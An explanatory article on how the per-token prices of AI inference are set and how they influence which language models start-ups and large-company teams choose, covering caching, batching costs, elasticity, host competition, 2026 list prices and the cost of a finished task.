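# How the Price of AI Inference Shapes Which Models Developers Choose, and Whether Company Size Matters

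## What does it mean for price to select among AI models?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text in reply. Most companies that build products on these models rent one instead of training their own. Their software sends a request through an API (application programming interface) to a model running on another company's computers, then receives the output. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and the company running the model bills for it by the token, a piece of text roughly three quarters of an English word long.

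Prices per token vary enormously, both within and between companies. On OpenAI's *Flagship models* price sheet of late November 2026, GPT-6 Astra costs exactly a hundred times as much as GPT-6 Luna at the same discounted level of service. In September 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page listed prices as low as $0.66 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's standard rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is $40. Gaps like these probably influence which models developers build on. It is harder to say how much, and whether they influence start-ups more than product teams in large companies, partly because "price selects" can mean two different things.

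### What the bill counts

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) study this market with usage data from two large sellers and distinguish four meters. OpenAI's standard rates for GPT-6.2 Astra on each meter are as follows.

| Meter | What it counts | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text the developer's software sends | $8.00 |
| Cached input | Text sent earlier and stored for reuse | $0.40 |
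| Output | Text the model generates as its answer | $40.00 |
| Reasoning | Intermediate text the model generates before its answer | $40.00 (the output rate) |

OpenAI charges its output rate for reasoning tokens, and Google quotes a single output price that includes them. These current prices do not support Demirer and colleagues' description of reasoning tokens as the most expensive kind. Reasoning is expensive because it uses so many tokens. In a sample record from OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, a request produces 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens that the developer never sees. At the Astra rate, that output costs about 4.7 cents, and the visible answer accounts for less than one cent. If the reasoning uses up the token limit before the answer begins, the developer pays but gets no answer.

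The charge for a request, as OpenAI sets it out for enterprise customers, is a plain sum:

charge = (input tokens × input rate) + (cached input tokens × cached rate) + (output tokens × output rate)

Caching can change the total a good deal. An application might send the same 20,000 tokens of instructions with every request, add 1,000 tokens of new text, and get 1,000 tokens back. Each request to GPT-6.2 Astra would cost 20.8 cents without caching, or 5.6 cents with the instructions already in the cache. The first request would cost more than 20.8 cents, because OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store text for thirty minutes. Two developers who face the same list price can therefore pay effective prices that differ almost fourfold.

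Other pricing terms widen the spread. Google halves its rates for batch work, which does not need an immediate answer, and reserves volume discounts for its enterprise tier, so a large company may pay less than a start-up for the same token. Token counts also vary between models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns that its newer models may divide the same text into up to 35 per cent more tokens than its older ones. List prices therefore only approximate what customers pay, sometimes poorly.

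### Who sells the tokens

Three kinds of business supply AI models to developers, and some companies are more than one kind. Model providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, develop the models. Inference hosts run models on their own or rented computers and sell the output. Marketplaces, such as OpenRouter, offer many models and hosts through one API and one account, and charge a fee.

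How much competition a developer sees depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. The provider of a closed model decides who may sell it. Anthropic, for instance, sells Claude Fable 5.2 directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Demirer and colleagues found that the hosts of a closed model nearly always charge the same price, which they attribute to contracts. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so any company with enough hardware can host it and undercut the other hosts. By December 2025, 14 open-weight models each had at least ten hosts on OpenRouter, often charging widely different prices. The number of hosts on OpenRouter had risen from 27 to 90 in about a year.

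A developer who wants to save money can therefore switch models, or keep the same model and switch hosts. Switching hosts is much easier because the model's parameters stay the same, whereas a new model may behave differently on every task the product performs. Hosts do, however, differ in speed and reliability.

### Elasticity, and whose elasticity

Economists measure the response to price by elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by 1 per cent. The number is normally negative, but economists usually drop the minus sign. If the elasticity for a model is 2, for example, cutting its price by 10 per cent, from $10 to $9 per million tokens, would raise developers' use by about 20 per cent, from 100 million to 120 million tokens a day.

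- With an elasticity of 0.5, use rises to 105 million tokens and daily spending falls from $1,000 to $945.
- With an elasticity of 2, use rises to 120 million tokens and daily spending rises to $1,080.

An elasticity of about one is the dividing line: above it, a price cut raises total spending.

The price elasticity depends on what became cheaper. If a single host cuts its price for an open-weight model, it can take customers from every other host of that model, so its elasticity should be high. If the model becomes cheaper at all its hosts, the extra use has to come from other models or from new work, so the response should be weaker. It should be weaker still if a provider cuts prices across its whole range, because the provider's models compete with one another and a cut to all of them creates less reason to switch between them. This internal competition can be strong. Demirer and colleagues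 found that after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the model's gains on OpenRouter nearly matched the losses of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while use of rival companies' models barely changed.

The price elasticity of demand for the market as a whole measures only additional use, because substitution within the market cancels out. This elasticity matters for the Jevons effect, in which a fall in unit cost raises total spending or resource use. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity only just above one for individual hosts and infer that the market-wide figure is lower, at least in the short run.

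However, we can infer almost nothing about selection from market-wide elasticity. If developers needed a fixed number of tokens whatever the price, market-wide elasticity would be zero, but cheap models could still completely replace expensive ones. Elasticity would be high if total use tripled after every price halved, yet each model could keep the same share of the market.

### Selection pressure

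Selection pressure on price is the tendency of a lower price to raise a model's share of use above what an otherwise equal but more expensive model would get. This can happen because buyers choose cheaper models, or because buyers that use cheaper models are more likely to survive and grow.

A little algebra separates the two. Let w be one buyer's share of all the tokens that developers use, and let x be the fraction of that buyer's tokens that goes to a given model. The model's market share S is the sum of w × x over all buyers. Over a year, say, the share changes by

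ΔS = Σ w·Δx + Σ x′·Δw

where Δ marks the change over the year and x′ is the fraction at the end of it (for a buyer that has closed down, the last fraction on record). The first sum is the switching channel: buyers of a given size move their work from one model to another. The second is the survival channel: buyers keep the models they have, but some of them grow while others shrink or fail.

A chart of market shares can look much the same whether companies switch to a cheap model or companies using an expensive one run out of money. Suppose ten start-ups use equal numbers of tokens, five on a cheap model and five on an expensive one. If one switches to the cheap model, that model's share rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If nobody switches but two companies using the expensive model run out of money, five of the remaining eight use the cheap model, and its share is 62.5 per cent.

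Neither sum isolates the effect of price, because buyers also switch for quality and companies also fail for reasons unrelated to their inference bills. Selection by price is only the part of each sum caused by a difference in cost.

### Selection that nobody intends

The survival channel is an old idea in economics. Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) argues that firms cannot maximise profit under uncertainty, as textbooks assumed they do. Each action has a range of possible outcomes, the ranges overlap, and nobody can know in advance which action will turn out best. The market still sorts firms, but by a cruder test: "those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear." The test ignores a firm's reasoning and motives, and a firm only has to be better than its actual competitors to pass it.

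Alchian imagines travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the travellers will be later, even though none of them planned a route. His example of rising wages is closer to how price selects among AI models. Suppose every businessman says that he does not adjust his workforce when wages rise. Firms that happen to use less labour will still have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm will come to use less labour even though no individual firm has changed.

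The same argument applies to inference as to labour. Founders might pick a model out of habit, or because a friend recommended it, and never look at the price. If the bills of companies using the expensive model exceed their revenue, the companies that survive will be more likely to use the cheap one. So a survey in which founders say price did not affect their choice is evidence against the switching channel only. Alchian made the same complaint about the questionnaires of his day.

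In Alchian's account, firms survive by making a profit, which depends on revenue as well as cost. A start-up that pays five times as much for inference but wins twice the customers may outlive a rival that spends less, in which case the survival channel favours the expensive model. Investors can also delay this selection by covering losses for years. The two channels can reinforce each other, because Alchian expected firms to copy whatever successful firms appear to have in common. If the surviving firms use a cheap model, newcomers may adopt it without doing their own calculations.

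### What would count as evidence

A rise in total use as prices fall does not show that price selects among models, because total use can rise without any change in each model's share. OpenRouter (2026) reported that its weekly volume grew from 5 trillion to 25 trillion tokens in six months, but better models, new kinds of product and a larger number of developers would all raise use even at constant prices. The trend in prices also depends on which price is measured. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a given level of capability fell sharply, yet the average price developers paid for input on OpenRouter stayed close to $1 per million tokens through 2025, as they moved to more capable models.

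Comparing the prices and popularity of different models is not much better, because good models tend to be both expensive and popular, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. When Demirer and colleagues compared prices within the same model instead of across models, their estimate of elasticity roughly doubled. New releases can also change price and quality at once. Anthropic charges a fifth less for Claude Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1 and reports much higher benchmark scores for it, so any gain in its share could come from either change.

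Better evidence for the switching channel comes from cases where the price changes but the model does not. For example, one host of an open-weight model may cut its rate while the others do not, or a provider may reprice an existing model. Google has announced that it will double its rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027. If use of the model then falls relative to similar models, price is the likely reason, although buyers who saw the notice may have left early. In OpenRouter data, some of buyers' apparent sensitivity to price comes from OpenRouter's software, which chooses a host partly on price unless the customer names one.

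Testing the survival channel requires records that are much harder to get. They would need to follow a group of similar companies from their founding, including those that failed, and compare each one's inference bill with its revenue. A list of thriving companies that use cheap models is not enough, because we can't learn much from survivors without knowing how many companies started. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. If two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead, about a hundred pairs will still be playing after ten years, by luck alone.

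### Two kinds of buyer, and where the data come from

In this comparison, a start-up developer works in a young company and pays for inference out of limited funds, either investors' money or early revenue. A product team in a large company has a budget that someone else sets and follows procurement rules that may restrict it to approved suppliers. Through the survival channel, an inference bill that revenue cannot cover may close a start-up, whereas in a large company it may end one product while the company and its other model use continue.

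Most of the public usage data describe buyers closer to the first kind. Demirer and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as mainly developers of apps and websites, disproportionately young and start-up-oriented, and programming makes up nearly half of recent use. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) call the platform's data representative of how people use language models, but all five work for OpenRouter or its investor Andreessen Horowitz. The more cautious description is easier to believe, both for that reason and because a marketplace whose selling point is easy switching will attract people who want to switch.

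Large companies do use OpenRouter. *OpenRouter*, Marks's profile for the research arm of an investment firm, lists developers at Zoom among its users, alongside start-ups such as Lovable and Replit. But Marks also reports that Netflix, Adobe and SAP use LiteLLM, software that does similar routing on a company's own systems and so can keep its data in-house. OpenRouter's figures don't include traffic routed that way.

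To study more established firms, Demirer and colleagues used data from AI Foundry, the model-hosting service of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure. In October 2025 Microsoft said the service had 80,000 customers, including 80 per cent of the Fortune 500. That 80 per cent is about 400 companies, or half of one per cent of the customers, so most customers are smaller organisations, even if the largest companies account for a large part of the tokens. The Azure records follow individual firms, unlike most of the OpenRouter data. However, they end in June 2025, and OpenAI's were the only widely used models on the service in that period, so the records are much better evidence of firms moving between OpenAI's models than of firms leaving for a cheaper provider.

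## What does it cost to produce a token, and what sets its price?

The price of a token eventually has to cover its share of the hardware cost, unless investors make up the difference. That share depends mostly on how many tokens a machine produces in an hour. A machine shared by many customers can produce fifty times as many as the same machine serving one customer.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

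A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are used in the calculations for every token. When a request arrives, the model first processes the prompt. Because all of the prompt's tokens are already available, the chip can fetch a parameter from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens in parallel. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), an engineering post, describes this as a single compute-intensive pass. The pass also fills the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each token so far.

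The model then generates its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again, along with the key-value cache, which grows with each step. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes about a thousand passes through the model, while a 20,000-token prompt may need only one.

When a chip generates a token, it spends most of its time waiting for memory, because moving the data takes much longer than the arithmetic. A faster processor with the same memory would therefore do little to speed up generation. Epoch AI, a research group, now rates chips for inference on their memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic speed. On this measure, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to the group's *Our latest work*.

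The two stages are the usual explanation for why output costs more than input. Demirer and colleagues found that the median output price on OpenRouter was three times the input price, and that half of the ratios lay between two and five. But *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that the ratio was higher for more capable models and that some hosts, including some cheap ones, charged the same for both kinds of token. Sellers evidently have some freedom in how they split their charges between input and output.

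### Sharing the hardware

Operators get around the memory limit by batching, which means generating tokens for many users at once. The chip fetches the parameters and uses them to produce one token for each user in the batch before fetching them again. The cost of a token then follows from a simple formula:

cost per million tokens = hourly hardware cost ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour

Suppose a server costs $24 an hour and generates 10,000 tokens a second. That is 36 million tokens an hour, or about $0.67 per million. If customers keep the server busy only half the time, it produces 18 million tokens an hour and the cost per million doubles to about $1.33.

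For example, a server that can read 14,000 gigabytes a second from memory could produce 10,000 tokens a second by serving 100 users at once, if the model's parameters take up 70 gigabytes and each user's key-value cache takes up 0.7 gigabytes. With one user, each step takes about 5 milliseconds and produces one token. With 100 users, the server reads the same parameters plus 100 caches, so each step takes 10 milliseconds but produces 100 tokens.

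| Users served at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 198 | $33.67 |
| 10 | 182 | 1,818 | $3.67 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | $0.67 |
| 300 | 50 | 15,000 | $0.44 |

Going from one user to 100 halves each user's speed and cuts the cost per token by 98 per cent. Going from 100 to 300 halves the speed again but cuts the cost by only a third, because users share the parameters but not the caches. The example leaves out the time for arithmetic and communication between chips, which also limits large batches.

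Batching lowers the cost per token most for hosts with plenty of traffic. In the example, a host with only ten simultaneous users pays more than five times as much per token as a host with 100, even though both rent the same server and run the same model.

Some providers also charge more for faster output. Anthropic runs Claude Fable 5.2 at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for double the price, according to its product page. The Chinese developer Moonshot also charges double for a version of its Kimi K3.1 Pro that is two to three times faster, as the programmer Simon Willison notes in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*. Smaller batches are one way to increase speed, but better hardware or software could do so too.

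Customers who can wait pay less. On OpenAI's September price sheet, a million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra cost $25, $50 or $100, depending on the level of service. These discounts make sense because an idle server costs nearly as much as a busy one. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion and its operating expenses at $0.9 billion a year. Spread over five years, for illustration, the up-front cost would be $7.6 billion a year, more than eight times the operating expenses.

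Suppose the owner of the server that is busy half the time charges $1.33 per million tokens and just breaks even. Filling the idle half with overnight work at half price would earn another $12 an hour and add very little to the running costs. The discounted price of $0.67 is therefore worth accepting, even though it would not cover the server's full cost at half utilisation. A token has no single cost, because an extra one costs very little while there is spare capacity and a good deal more when the owner has to buy another server to produce it.

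### Getting more from each pass

Sparse models, also known as mixture-of-experts models, reduce the work per token by using only some of their parameters for each one. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, which Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, counts as an 18-fold reduction in computation.

The saving in cost is smaller because the server still has to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory. Different tokens in a batch also use different parameters, so a large batch may need most of them at every step. Prices are consistent with this. When MIRI compared five sparse models with ordinary ones in early 2025, three were priced about the same as an ordinary model between their active and total size, and the other two were priced higher than an ordinary model of their total size. This is only a rough check because it covers so few models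 and hosts, but the prices show no clear sign of an 18-fold saving.

With prompt caching, if two requests begin with exactly the same text, the host can keep the key-value cache from the first and skip that part of the calculation in the second. Each stored result depends on all the text before it, so changing one word near the start of a prompt makes the cache useless from that point on. For this reason, the software that runs OpenAI's agents adds new material only at the end of the conversation and always lists the agent's tools in the same order.

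Holding a cache takes up memory, and some providers charge more to hold it longer. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists storing text at 1.25 times the normal input rate for five minutes and twice the rate for an hour. Reading it back usually costs a tenth of the normal rate. Sending the same text twice within five minutes therefore costs 1.35 times the rate with caching, compared with 2 times without. With the one-hour option, sending it twice costs 2.1 times the rate, so the developer saves money only from the second reuse.

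The price of cached input has also fallen faster than that of other tokens. Willison points out that when GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cut prices by 20 per cent for input and output but by 60 per cent for cached input. Agents benefit most, since they resend their growing history with every step.

Speculative decoding speeds up token generation. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. If it accepts three of four draft tokens, the system gets at least three tokens from one reading of the parameters. This works because the chip has spare arithmetic capacity while it waits for memory. Larger batches use more of that capacity, so the advantage shrinks as batches grow. OpenAI reports that a better draft model for GPT-5.6 Sol made token generation more than 15 per cent more efficient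 than with the earlier draft model. The gain over using no draft model would be larger.

Long prompts, by contrast, raise the cost per token, because a bigger cache leaves room for fewer users. OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input price for long prompts and raises its output price by half. Anthropic faces much the same physical constraints but has chosen, on most of its recent models, to charge the same rate per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000.

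### Many hosts or one owner

Textbook economics predicts that the price of an open-weight model will settle close to cost, because a host that charges a large margin should lose customers to a cheaper one. The cheapest hosts do seem to price this way. MIRI compared the lowest prices for nine open-weight models of different sizes and found that price rose almost linearly with size, at about $0.03 per million tokens plus $0.02 for every ten billion parameters. This formula gives $0.17 for a 70-billion-parameter model, and the lowest actual price was $0.20. A relationship this regular probably reflects cost, although the cheapest hosts may have been selling at a loss to attract customers.

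The other hosts' prices are harder to explain. Around the start of 2025, the cheapest host of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B charged $0.20 per million tokens, the median host about $0.70 and the most expensive $2.90. For the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, prices ranged from $0.90 to $9.50. MIRI compares this spread to petrol selling for $4 on one side of the street and $40 on the other.

Hosts still charged different prices for the same model at the end of 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that the standard deviation of hosts' prices on OpenRouter reached 1.7 times the average price for some open-weight models (a coefficient of variation of 1.7).

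Part of the spread comes from differences in service. Demirer and colleagues found that hosts with faster output charged more, as the economics of batching would suggest, but they found no significant link between price and the other qualities they measured, such as the delay before the first token. Some hosts also store the parameters at lower precision, which makes the model cheaper to run but can change its answers. Others may have better software or cheaper chips. The highest prices may matter little in practice, because a list price doesn't show how many customers pay it. Some customers pay more than they need to, perhaps because their company already has an account with a large cloud provider or because the bill is too small to be worth shopping around.

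The link between price and cost is looser for a closed model, which has no such competition among its hosts. MIRI estimated the cost of running a model the size of the original GPT-4, whose design was only rumoured. The launch price of $37.50 was 2, 4.5 or 18 times that cost, depending on whose hosting prices MIRI used as a proxy for cost. Those hosting prices date from around the start of 2025, but the model dates from 2023, when inference was less efficient, so the estimate probably overstates the margin.

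A rival's entry can reveal more about how far a price exceeds cost. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, its first reasoning model. In early 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, and charged $0.55. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning reflected market power, because nobody could have sold it profitably at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. This assumes that DeepSeek made a profit and that the two models were similar in size, neither of which is certain. Still, only a very large difference in cost could explain a 27-fold difference in price.

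The prices of open-weight models also change more often than those of closed models. Demirer and colleagues found that prices on OpenRouter changed in 5.5 per cent of weekly observations for open-weight models and 1.8 per cent for closed ones. When they weighted the observations by use, the figures were 10.5 and 0.9 per cent. At those rates, the price of a heavily used open-weight model at a given host would change about every ten weeks, and that of a heavily used closed model about once every two years. Since leading models rarely stay popular for that long, most closed models never changed from their launch price. New versions often kept the previous version's price, as Claude 4 Sonnet kept that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

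These are public list prices, which small developers generally pay. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case, so what large companies pay for closed models may change more often than list prices do. The figures end in December 2025, and list prices have been less rigid since. In 2026 Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon at an introductory price and doubled it on 1 December, and OpenAI sharply cut the price of a model that was three weeks old.

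### OpenAI's price cut of July 2026

OpenAI published figures for that price cut and for a change in cost within two days, which gives an unusual chance to compare the two. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of three models, by 80 per cent and that of the mid-sized Terra by 20 per cent (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). The price of Sol, the largest, stayed the same. OpenAI said it was passing on gains in efficiency.

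OpenAI had described those gains the day before. Sol, working through the company's coding agent, had rewritten much of the low-level software that runs the models' calculations on the chips. Even when each calculation is fast, chips can sit idle while they wait for data or for one another, so Sol looked for work that they could do in advance, do in parallel or skip. These and other improvements to the same software cut serving costs by 20 per cent. The better draft model made generation 15 per cent more efficient. OpenAI also spread requests more evenly across its machines, which it says "dramatically reduced" costs, but it gave no figure.

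If the two published gains are independent and the second applies in full, the cost per token is 0.80 ÷ 1.15, or about 70 per cent of what it was. That fall of about 30 per cent easily covers Terra's price cut. For Luna's cost to have fallen as far as its price, better load balancing and any other improvements would have had to remove 71 per cent of the remaining cost.

That is possible, since an uneven load can waste a lot of hardware. But the engineering post describes improvements to a system that serves the whole GPT-5.6 family, and it doesn't explain why Luna's costs would have fallen so much further than Terra's or Sol's. More likely, OpenAI had been earning a large margin on Luna, or it accepted a much smaller one. If costs fell by 30 per cent and Luna at least breaks even at its new price, its old price must have been at least about three and a half times its cost.

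The reported savings therefore explain only part of the largest cut. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. In July, before the cut, Luna cost $1 for input and $6 for output. By late September, OpenAI had replaced it with GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output.

### List prices in December 2026

The table gives the latest list prices for standard service and short prompts. Willison reported the prices of GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Muse Ember when they were released. The other prices come from the providers' pages, the oldest of which dates from early October. The Gemini prices are from Google Cloud, and those of Terra and GPT-6 Luna are from OpenAI's help pages.

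| Provider | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $10.00 |
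| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Meta | Muse Ember | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Providers seem to set these prices partly by looking at one another's, rather than by cost alone. The companies run models of different designs on different chips, yet three of them charge exactly $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output on their smallest model, and OpenAI and Anthropic charge the same as each other for their largest. The output price is five times the input price in every row, although the true cost ratio must vary with the model and how people use it. The smallest models do differ in how their prices rise for long prompts. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, while GPT-6 Luna's input price doubles after 272,000.

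### Falling prices, flat bills

Whether AI is getting cheaper depends on what is held constant. For a given level of performance, prices are falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Over three years, that cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

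The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when a model first reaches it, by 66 per cent a quarter. Two years later, it falls by 32 per cent a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. A developer who can wait three months for a new capability may pay a third as much as one who needs it immediately.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress*, a late-2025 study of the same question, cites earlier work by Epoch AI that found yearly price falls of between 10-fold and 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a study of what it costs to get a correct answer, which found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics benchmark and only a 3.2-fold fall on another. Roodman and Bye warn against reading their own figures as exact, since benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI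 costs in real use. Nils Lehr, a reader, commented under their article that AI companies have made large losses, so some of the fall in price may be a subsidy from investors rather than a fall in cost.

Comparing successive models at the same position in a provider's range instead can show no change in list price. GPT-6.2 Sol costs the same as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Sol did, but each version performed better than the last, so the price of a given level of performance still fell.

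OpenAI's top models have become more expensive. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 for input and $14 for output (SiliconANGLE, 2025). GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026 at $10 and $50, and even after November's price cut, GPT-6.2 Astra costs 4.6 times as much as GPT-5.2 did for input and 2.9 times as much for output. OpenAI says Astra finishes tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries, which would offset some of the difference. The increase comes largely from the addition of a more expensive tier, and GPT-6.2 Sol is available for about what GPT-5.2 cost.

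Anthropic, by contrast, charged $15 and $75 per million input and output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 flagship, nearly double what it now charges for Fable 5.2. So flagship prices are rising at OpenAI in 2026, but they have not risen across the whole industry over a longer period.

Du reports a similar split across the market. In 62 price records from 2020 to 2026, the price of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years and that of mid-priced models every 1.6 years, while flagship prices showed no clear trend. This split is hard to interpret because Du defines a flagship as any model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens. A model whose price falls below $5 therefore leaves the group, and the group's average can never fall below $5. Even for the cheaper groups, time explains less than a third of the variation in price.

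The average price developers pay did not fall lastingly during 2025, at least on OpenRouter, where many customers are start-ups. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price of output moved between about $2 and $4 per million tokens, while the average price of input stayed near $1. The data do not include discounts for cached text, so the true averages were somewhat lower and may have fallen as caching spread. The data also end before the arrival of the $0.10 models and the $40 ones, which pull the average in opposite directions.

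## What does a finished task cost, and how do developers lower it?

A model with a low price per token can still cost more to run, because models use very different numbers of tokens for the same task. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on 12 sets of tasks, from competition mathematics to work by agents. In 32 per cent of comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more to run. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80 per cent below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but its total bill was 38 per cent higher.

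In this test, a developer who relied on list prices to choose between two models would have picked the wrong one about one time in three. A coin toss would be wrong half the time, so list prices are still some use as a guide.

### Why cheap tokens can make an expensive answer

The first version of the paper includes a competition problem that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved by much the same method. GPT-5.2 generated 461 reasoning tokens before its answer, while Gemini generated 11,749. Including the answer, GPT-5.2 used 1,023 tokens at $14 per million, or about 1.4 cents. Gemini used 12,335 tokens at $3 per million, or about 3.7 cents.

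Differences in reasoning account for most of the reversals. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the bills without reasoning tokens, the number of reversals fell by 70 per cent. They also found that the same model could use up to 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens on one run of a question as on another, so a developer can't learn much from a single trial. However, the study measured only cost, and some of the models with surprisingly small bills may have given worse answers.

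The cost of an agent's task also depends on how many steps it takes. Chen and colleagues found that one model could take ten times as many steps as another on the same task. Because an agent resends its history at every step, the cost grows faster than the number of steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, a 10-step task sends 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 20,000 = 110,000 input tokens, while a 20-step task sends 420,000, almost four times as many.

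Developers can control some of this cost through the effort setting on many reasoning models, which changes how much a model reasons before it answers. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) compared requests to one model that asked for high effort with those that left the setting out. High-effort requests cost about one cent more each, and their estimated cost per correct answer was also higher, so the extra reasoning did not pay for itself in that test.

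A model with a lower token price often costs less per task too, but the gap is smaller than the gap in token prices. OpenCode's *Compare AI models* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at $50 per million output tokens, about 11 times the $4.40 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. But when the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran both models on its own tests, Fable 5.1 at low effort cost $2.37 per task, about 2.5 times the $0.96 for GLM-5.2 at maximum effort, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2*. GLM-5.2 uses a lot of tokens. It generated about 43,000 output tokens per task on the firm's tests, compared with 26,000 for its predecessor, according to Willison.

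A model can also use fewer tokens and still cost more. Claude Opus 4.5 needed 48 million tokens to complete an earlier version of the same tests, while GPT-5.1 needed 81 million. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that the tests nevertheless cost $1,498 with Opus and $859 with GPT-5.1.

### Two upgrades, measured from the bills

GPT-5.5 launched in April 2026 at twice the price of GPT-5.4, with input tokens rising from $2.50 to $5 per million and output tokens from $15 to $30. OpenRouter's *GPT-5.5 Price Increase* (Summerville, 2026) compares bills from a few days before and after the launch for OpenRouter users whose most-used model changed from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Their cost for a given amount of text rose by 49 to 92 per cent, depending on prompt length.

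Claude Opus 4.7 is the opposite case. Anthropic kept the list price of Opus 4.6 but changed the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, applied the same method to more than a million requests and found that the new tokenizer produced 32 to 45 per cent more tokens. Costs rose by 12 to 27 per cent for all but the shortest prompts.

| Prompt length (tokens) | GPT-5.5: median answer length | GPT-5.5: cost | Opus 4.7: tokens for similar text | Opus 4.7: cost |
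|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | +7% | +92% | +45% | −2% |
| 2,000–10,000 | +52% | +69% | +42% | +27% |
| 10,000–25,000 | −32% | +51% | +34% | +25% |
| 25,000–50,000 | −19% | +62% | +32% | +21% |
| 50,000–128,000 | −28% | +49% | +32% | +12% |
| Over 128,000 | −34% | +85% | +33% | +15% |

GPT-5.5's shorter answers, which Summerville credits with offsetting part of the price increase, can't account for the whole offset. With prompts of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, answers got longer, yet the cost rose by much less than 100 per cent. With very long prompts, the answer is a tiny part of the bill. At GPT-5.4's average cost of $0.74 per million tokens, a 50,000-token prompt cost about 3.7 cents, of which the median answer accounted for less than 0.3 cents. Unless a few very long answers raised the average, something else must have held the cost down, most likely that users read more of their text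 from the cache.

The same goes for Opus 4.7. Summerville points out that most of the extra tokens in long prompts were cached, which made them much cheaper. But if the cached share had stayed the same after the switch, input costs would have risen by about a third, in line with the number of tokens. An increase of 12 or 15 per cent suggests that the cached share went up.

The tokenizer's effect also depends on the type of input. Willison found that Opus 4.7 used 46 per cent more tokens than Opus 4.6 for a long plain-text prompt, but only 8 per cent more for a 30-page PDF and about the same number for a small image.

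These figures measure the effective price well, but they don't show the cost of a finished task. If GPT-5.5 needed fewer attempts than GPT-5.4, its cost per task rose less than the table suggests. The figures also leave out everyone who saw the new price and stayed with the old model. They cover only OpenRouter users, many of them programmers at start-ups, so a large company with negotiated discounts might have seen quite different changes.

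### The cost of a success

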